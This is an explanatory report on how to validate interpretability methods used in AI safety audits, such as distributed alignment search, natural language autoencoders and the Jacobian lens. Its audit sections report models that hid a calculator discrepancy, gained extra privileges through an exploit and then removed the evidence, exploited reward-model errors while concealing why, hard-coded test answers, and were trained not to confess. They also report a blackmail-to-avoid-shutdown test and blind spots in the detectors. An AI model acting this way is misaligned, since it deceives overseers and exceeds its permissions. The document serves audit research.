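$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

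and refuses if $h_1+h_2-1.8$ is positive. The proposed algorithm stores "test" and "harmful" as two separate variables and refuses if both are true.

In one example, the base is a harmful request that doesn't look like a test, $(0,1)$, and the source is one that does, $(1,1)$. In the algorithm, copying the source's value of "test" into the base makes both variables true, so the algorithm refuses. In the network, the base activation is $(-0.34, 0.94)$ and the source activation is $(0.60, 1.28)$. Copying only $h_1$ from the source gives $(0.60, 0.94)$ and an output of $-0.26$, so the network doesn't refuse, contrary to the algorithm's prediction.

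The network has mixed the two variables by a rotation of 20 degrees. Rotating back gives

$$y_1 = 0.94h_1+0.34h_2 = x_1,\qquad y_2=-0.34h_1+0.94h_2=x_2.$$

Copying $y_1$ instead and undoing the rotation gives $(0.60,1.28)$ and an output of $0.08$. The network now refuses, as predicted. With these coordinates, the network's behavior matches the algorithm's on all 16 pairs of base and source, so DAS could reach 100% by learning this rotation.

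Copying the unrotated $h_1$ also agrees with the algorithm on 15 of the 16 pairs (94%), and a network that never refused would agree on 12 (75%). A high interchange accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, especially if most swaps should leave the output unchanged.

### What trained alignments found

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their main algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. At the first layer, DAS reached 100% agreement with this algorithm, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. At the third layer, DAS was close to chance (50%). It also stayed near chance for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. So a rotation could not fit every algorithm at every layer, although these scores are the best of three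 runs on the training data.

A subspace can score perfectly on an intervention test and still be mislabeled. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second". A second rotation then split this subspace into parts that stored the two words separately, with 97–98% agreement, so the subspace seems to have stored the words rather than their relation. Similarly, a "test" subspace could turn out to store an exam layout and an academic topic.

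DAS can also find structure in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues applied it to random networks that performed at chance. It could not improve agreement in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. They interpret this as a sign that DAS cannot build new behaviour from random structure. The result supports their interpretation only for small networks, since larger ones contain more random mechanisms that the optimiser can select.

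*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) measured how much this matters in language models, using nine Pythia models and 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Each intervention replaced the model's activation along a single direction with its value from another input, the source. One measure was how far this shifted the log-odds towards the source's answer. The other, selectivity, adjusts that shift for how well the method can impose an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs. This second measure adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions.

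| Method | Effect, Pythia-410M | Selectivity, Pythia-410M | Effect, Pythia-6.9B | Selectivity, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.24 | 3.96 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.69 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 3.22 | 3.33 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but the linear probe was more selective in every model with at least 160 million parameters. In the three largest models, even the difference of means was more selective than DAS. Much of DAS's advantage therefore came from its ability to make the model produce whatever output was used as the training target. DAS may still be the best choice for controlling an output, but its large raw effect is weak evidence that it has located a variable the model already uses.

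### Success through an idle pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a different objection. A swap can produce the predicted output on new inputs and still work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,0,x),\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3.$$

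The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected but is zero for every input. The third carries the signal. Suppose we swap along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, with $x=1$ as the base and $x=5$ as the source. The base activation $(1,0,1)$ becomes $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as if we had replaced the input itself. But the third unit, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. The output changed because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap added half of that difference to the second unit.

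Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go shopping and the sentence ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name, and found no significant role for the MLP at layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the preference reversed on average.

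| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

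In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depended on a part that the MLP's output matrix cannot pass on. Replacing the whole MLP activation, which should include any variable stored there, slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without the part that the three main attention heads for this task do not read. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence that a successful swap inside an MLP need not reflect anything the MLP learned.

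### The reply to the subspace illusion

Several developers of DAS replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and consider these results real facts about distributed representations. They point out that a network's activations usually vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so a good explanation can also have a disconnected part.

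They try to show this with the same three-unit network. The direction $(0,0,1)$ reads the unit that carries the signal, so it should pass the test. Its connected part is $(0,0.4,0.2)$, and by their calculation, a swap along this part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But they leave the connected part shorter than length 1, while Makelov and colleagues define a swap with a direction of length 1. Rescaling the connected part to that length moves the output to 5. The rescaled connected part of the suspicious direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ would also move it to 5, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The three-unit network therefore cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

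Wu and colleagues have a better objection to the GPT-2 result, which is that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers. They would count that as a failure to find anything. A 47% fall in the model's preference can leave almost every answer the same. Makelov and colleagues respond in their own paper that several components often contribute to one answer, so three with an effect of this size could change it. Both measures are useful, and reporting only the change in preference could make a weak intervention look successful.

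Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on one pair may only make the model output the source's answer. DAS has learned parameters, so researchers should train it on many examples and test it on different ones. The criticism weakens the result on facts but not the one on names, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

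Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. The MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, and the swap might reveal one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think so many layers are unlikely to contain such pairs. For an audit, the result of swapping the whole component matters more than what the effect is called. If replacing the entire activation doesn't change the behaviour, the auditor should not report that the model normally relies on a variable inside it. Both groups found a strong effect in the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues measured about 70% interchange accuracy.

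### Any algorithm can fit with a flexible enough map

DAS uses a rotation, but the theory behind it also allows non-linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, almost any network can match any algorithm for its task perfectly. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
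- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof extends the reasoning behind Hewitt and Liang's warning about probes. Since each input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it, and store each variable in a separate coordinate and everything else in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the inverse of the map turns the new coordinates into an activation from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. The map has then done the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

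The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training finds one. They replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. On the matching-pairs task, rotations worked much worse at the third layer, as in the original study, but the non-linear map was nearly perfect at every layer. It still reached more than 80% accuracy when the network under study had random weights.

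The same problem appeared in language models. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters cannot complete a sentence with the right name. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned them with an algorithm for this task, and aligned randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. Pythia-410M began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect agreement before, during and after this point, so its score could not be used to tell what the model had learned. The score of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

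These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task. But even the non-linear map stayed near 50% on the algorithm that stores the first object's identity. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small. A flexible map can therefore produce a false finding for one algorithm and miss information needed for another.

### What the restrictions and controls restore

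A linear map is a sensible default because it cannot do most of the computation described in the proof. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no one had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some variables need several linear dimensions. This is only weak evidence that such representations are absent, because most researchers have searched with linear maps, and small recurrent networks do have non-linear representations. Requiring the map to be linear is not enough by itself, since both the arbitrary mappings in *CausalGym* and the idle pathway in GPT-2 involved single linear directions.

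Testing on held-out data helps detect memorised answers. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map no longer generalised, and its agreement was low. But the MLP direction in GPT-2 still had its effect on new names and templates, so held-out data cannot rule out that an intervention works through an idle pathway. Ruling this out requires swapping the whole component and checking the disconnected part of the direction.

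If a map reaches 100% on both the trained network and a random one, its success is not evidence about training. But randomising the entire network may miss an idle pathway, because such a pathway can depend on trained layers before and after the component. Makelov and colleagues randomised only the MLP, which is a better check for idle pathways.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds three restrictions: giving the algorithm's variables separate parts of the network, penalising maps that ignore causal influences, and changing several variables at once to test how they interact. According to the paper, these reduce the problem of contrived maps but do not eliminate it.

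Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a model refuses harmful requests more often because it recognises a test. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the hypothesis and the map first.** Choose the algorithm, a linear map with few dimensions and a small set of residual-stream layers before looking at the results.
2. **Include a rival algorithm.** Replace "test" with "exam layout", and use pairs of prompts on which the two algorithms predict different answers. Otherwise a perfect score cannot distinguish them.
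3. **Test on new material.** Keep whole layouts, topics and ways of announcing a test out of training. Report how many answers changed, as well as the shift in log-odds, and compare the score with a swap that does nothing.
4. **Train the controls in the same way.** Fit the map again on a random copy of the network, and on the trained network with arbitrary target outputs.
5. **Swap the whole activation.** If this does not change refusals, a successful swap along a trained direction is suspect.
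6. **Ablate the direction and refit a probe.** If refusals stay the same but the new probe still recognises tests, the ablation has not shown that the model ignores the information.
7. **Try a difference of means.** If swapping along it changes the answers nearly as often, use it instead of DAS, because no optimiser searched for a direction that would produce the predicted output.

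## Judging an audit claim that rests on a trained method

An audit claim is a statement about the safety of one model, such as "it suspected a test but did not say so" or "it has no hidden goal". An auditor can use a trained method to suggest such a claim, to support it, or to certify that something is absent, and each use needs different evidence.

A method that only suggests hypotheses has to be right often enough to justify the time spent on false leads. It may confabulate and have unknown error rates, as long as the auditor tests each hypothesis by other means. To use the method as evidence for a hypothesis, the auditor has to show that it would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false. To certify that a model lacks a property, the auditor has to show that the method would probably have found the property if it were there. This is the hardest to show, because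 nobody has a collection of naturally occurring hidden goals on which to measure how many a method finds.

In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda judges the Jacobian lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them. He was particularly impressed by a case where the lens indicated that a model had recognised a prompt injection in its search results, an explanation he would not have thought of himself. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique reliably flags everything that matters.

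### Tracing Russian replies to faulty training data

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about late-night despair and mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to Russian in the autoencoder's descriptions before the word "vodka" appeared. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

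They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. A verbalizer that mentioned foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

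The faulty data are strong evidence because they don't depend on the autoencoder. They would exist even if every description had been false. Retraining the model without them would decisively test whether they caused the switching.

The data do not confirm the more specific claim that the model represented the user as Russian before it read "vodka". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens, applied at one layer to the same transcript, showed no Russian-specific tokens before that word. The lens may have missed the representation, but the two methods disagree, so this claim is less secure than the explanation from the training data.

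In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the calculator. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features contribute to an output, and found a feature for "ends in 91" already active on the question. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Quoting the word "deception" without saying where it appeared would have supported a much more serious accusation.

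Audits of later models raise the same problem with motives. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's output described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript shows what the model did, so only the claim about its motive depends on the trained method.

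Bazzani and Mossing also tested autoencoders on the simpler question of whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor a better training recipe improved the results.

### Measuring suspicion that the model did not voice

Nobody can look up what Opus 4.6 suspected during a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of suspicion changed when the suspicion should have changed.

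For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model flagged at least one description. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the grading model's grades matched theirs 97% of the time.

According to Anthropic, this measure indicated awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The measure flagged two of 50 internal sessions with the coding tool Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

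When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one. They also steered the model using the difference between prompts that announced a test and prompts that didn't. Steering towards the announcement raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.

These checks leave some alternative explanations open. Because one flag is enough, small error rates add up. If the method wrongly flagged 0.6% of descriptions, independently of one another, about 26% of transcripts would count as aware:

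$$1-(1-0.006)^{50}\approx 0.26.$$

The low rate in Claude Code sessions makes such an error rate unlikely for coding text in general, but the error rate could still be that high for text in a benchmark format. One description counted as showing awareness contained only the observation that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A model can recognise a format without suspecting that it is being tested, as with the layout that misled Devbunova's probe.

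Rewriting the prompts doesn't settle this, because someone who read only the text would also see fewer signs of a test. Steering is a better check because it changes the activations directly. But it shows only that the autoencoder can detect a testing direction the researchers added, not that the direction was there before.

An input-only baseline would help here. A language model would read each transcript up to the same 50 tokens, without the activations, and the same grader would score what it wrote. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that publicly released autoencoders act largely as summarisers of their input, which makes this baseline seem more important.

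The measure can also miss suspicion. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion. The descriptions did not mention suspicion even at tokens next to where the model voiced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. A reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

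The Jacobian lens gave partly independent support. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* scored each position by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. This score separated positions flagged by the autoencoder method from unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853. It also moved in the expected direction under steering and fell on all eleven rewritten evaluations.

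Nanda thinks the agreement somewhat corroborates both methods. If the lens showed evaluation awareness that a model had not voiced, he would moderately raise his probability that the model was aware. However, both methods read the same model's activations, and both could be detecting benchmark format instead of evaluation awareness. Their agreement does not rule this out.

It is harder still to show that a model's unvoiced suspicion of being tested changes its behaviour. The Jacobian-lens researchers report that removing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Nanda expects part of this effect to be real, but he points out that the intervention may simply stop the model from writing that the scenario is a test, which would affect everything it writes afterwards.

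### When most alarms are false

Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 1% of transcripts. A detector flags 90% of the transcripts that contain it and 2% of those that don't. Among 100,000 transcripts, 1,000 contain the behaviour and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 1,980 of the other 99,000. Only about 31% of its alarms are correct:

$$\frac{0.01\times0.90}{0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.02}\approx0.31.$$

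An alarm raises the probability of the behaviour from 1% to 31%. This makes the detector useful for choosing which transcripts to investigate, but an auditor who treated each alarm as a finding would be wrong about 69% of the time.

If a second method had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first method's, it would confirm 810 of the true alarms and about 40 of the false ones. About 95% of the transcripts flagged by both methods would then be true alarms. If both methods made the same mistakes, for example because both reacted to exam layout, the figure would stay at 31%.

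False alarms also distort estimates of how common a behaviour is. The detector in the example flags 2.88% of transcripts, almost three times the true rate. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for this:

$$\frac{0.0288-0.02}{0.90-0.02}=0.01.$$

Nobody can make this correction for the 16% and 26% measured on Opus 4.6, because the error rates for unvoiced suspicion are unknown.

Real audits can involve even rarer events. In the comparison with the Jacobian lens, the autoencoder method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions, or 0.2%. The AUROC of 0.853 comes from a sample in which a quarter of the positions were flagged. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the flagged positions are, but the proportion of correct alarms does. If the lens scores of flagged and unflagged positions followed normal distributions of equal width, a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of unflagged positions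 would catch about 44% of flagged ones. In the full set, fewer than 2% of the lens's alarms would then match a flag from the autoencoder.

### Auditing agents and planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how often an audit succeeds by planting a behaviour in a model and asking an auditor to find it. The auditor is now often a language model agent that questions the target model and calls interpretability tools.

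Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned about these errors from documents describing an invented academic study. It then learned to act on 47 of them, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, while concealing why. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such errors.

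According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on generic data revealed individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but not the motive behind them. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the SAE added nothing.

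This is a clear advantage over SAEs, but the test favoured the autoencoder in two ways:

- The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had the invented study in its own weights. It could have mentioned reward models partly from its own knowledge. A verbalizer that started from a clean copy of Haiku would show how much came from the activations.
- The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned some of the habits but not the motive. An auditor without that prior knowledge could easily have chosen the later layer.

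The Jacobian lens has not had a comparable success-rate test against autoencoders. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a test in which agents received six Opus 4.6 transcripts and 18 claims to assess, and their answers and evidence were scored from 0 to 10. Agents with the lens did about as well as agents with an autoencoder on four transcripts. The lens agents did worse on the language switch (6.0 against 9.9) and on a case where the model gave an even number because the prompt rewarded it (4.5 against 10.0). But the correct answers came from the earlier autoencoder study, so the scores partly measure agreement with the autoencoder.

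Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret loyalty to one country's interests, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
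|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the start of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations. The five interpretability tools helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by about 4 points on models with the stronger training. The logit lens and SAEs helped little on any type of model. The benchmark did not include natural language autoencoders or the Jacobian lens.

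An agent can also fail to use good evidence. On a model that cheated by hard-coding the answers to programming tests, SAE features pointed to competitive programming, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents pursued these false leads.

AuditBench's success rates are unsuitable for deciding how far to trust an accusation, because they do not measure how often an agent would accuse a model with no planted behaviour. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the agent always submits ten guesses. Anyone adapting the benchmark for this purpose should add clean models and let the agent report that it found nothing.

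### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely in ordinary training. Nanda has a similar doubt about a Jacobian lens result. The lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to appease biased reward models, but he suspects that planting a behaviour can make a model think constantly about the narrow subject of its fine-tuning.

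Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters. Within each family of models, they used seven training methods, adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often. Interpretability methods still varied widely in how well they revealed it. Reordering the training data made little difference for the one quirk they checked, so chance in training probably does not explain the variation.

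Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating a directly trained model's replies, and 10.8% in models where researchers had worked it into the original preference training. The last method is probably closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise in practice. The quirks were harmless and the models small, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models, but the results suggest that success rates on conventionally planted behaviours are too optimistic.

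No simple correction is available. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data did not reliably hide the quirks, although it had in work by Minder and colleagues. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) audited 163 models with planted medical biases and found that how much each tool helped depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens, SAE features and honesty steering all helped to reveal a bias towards low doses for Asian patients. For a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, honesty steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

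The relationship between damage from fine-tuning and how easy a bias was to find differed between biases. Models with the race bias showed more signs of it in the Jacobian lens if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but models with a gender bias showed fewer if they had kept more of their chat quality. An auditor should therefore report detection rates separately for several behaviours and training methods instead of one average.

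### What a failed search shows

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive. An audit would find such a motive 15% of the time, the upper figure from the Haiku test, and would never invent one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.6%:

$$\frac{0.10\times0.85}{0.10\times0.85+0.90}\approx0.086.$$

If a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden motive before an audit, and the audit finds none, that chance would fall to about 4.5%. This assumes the audit raises no false alarms and detects 58% of hidden motives, the best rate in AuditBench. To bring the chance down to 1%, the audit would have to detect about 91% of them, and natural motives may be harder to find than planted ones.

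Repeating the audit helps only if a later run can succeed where an earlier one failed. An agent with an autoencoder at the wrong layer may fail every time.

An audit's conclusions also depend on how much of the transcript the method covers. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing needed fewer descriptions because they described averages over windows of many tokens. Averaging made it harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, but it made signs of fabrication easier to find until the window became longer than the fabricated passage. A null result therefore applies only to signals that the chosen window could have revealed.

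None of these results can support the claim that a model has no hidden goal. An auditor can instead write that a named procedure, applied to named layers and transcripts, found no sign of one, and state what share of deliberately planted goals the same procedure found.

### Minimum evidence for each claim

The first five rows of this table list the possible meanings of "the model represents that it is being tested", and the other rows list claims that audits commonly make.

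| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | If the prompt settles the answer, almost no evidence is needed. Otherwise, the method must beat a reader that has only the text. |
| A simple function can read it | A linear probe or difference of means works on new layouts and sources, and clearly beats labels shuffled within each layout. |
| Training put it there | The score clearly exceeds that of random layers with the trained embeddings. If the claim is about this model in particular, it also exceeds another trained model's score. |
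| The model uses it | A swap or ablation changes behaviour on new prompts, while a random direction does not. For a swap, replacing the whole activation has a similar effect. |
| A description of it in words is true | The theme recurs at several tokens, a reader of the text alone does not produce it, and a different kind of method confirms it. |
| The model suspects tests more often in one set of transcripts than in another | The sets match in layout and topic, the same flagging rule applies to both, and an input-only reader does not show the same difference. |
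| It suspected a test in this transcript but did not say so | The description meets the standard above, its error rates and the behaviour's base rate make the alarm credible, and the model's written reasoning contains no such suspicion. |
| Certain training data caused the behaviour | The auditor has found the data, and a model retrained without them behaves differently. |
| The model has no hidden goal | No current method is sufficient. The auditor can report only a failed search and its detection rate on planted goals. |

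If a claim names a single SAE feature, that feature should also reappear in SAEs trained from independent random starts and outperform the best feature of a partly random dictionary.

### What an audit report should disclose

Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. Outsiders often cannot open the audited model, so they depend on what the auditor discloses. At a minimum, a report should state:

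1. What the researchers fitted, including the layer, token positions, number of parameters and starting weights. For a verbalizer, this includes whether it began as a copy of the audited model.
2. What data they used to fit each part, and whether any of it resembles the transcripts under audit.
3. How many layers, features, prompts and thresholds they tried before choosing the ones they report.
4. Which controls they ran, with all the scores, and which relevant controls they left out.
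5. How often the method misses the behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, on what data they measured this, and how common they expect the behaviour to be.
6. Who ran the confirming checks, and whether those checks share training data, activations or a grading model with the original method. Anthropic ran the checks on Opus 4.6 itself.
7. What a null result means, including which transcripts and positions the search covered, how often the same procedure finds planted cases, and which forms of the behaviour it could not have detected.
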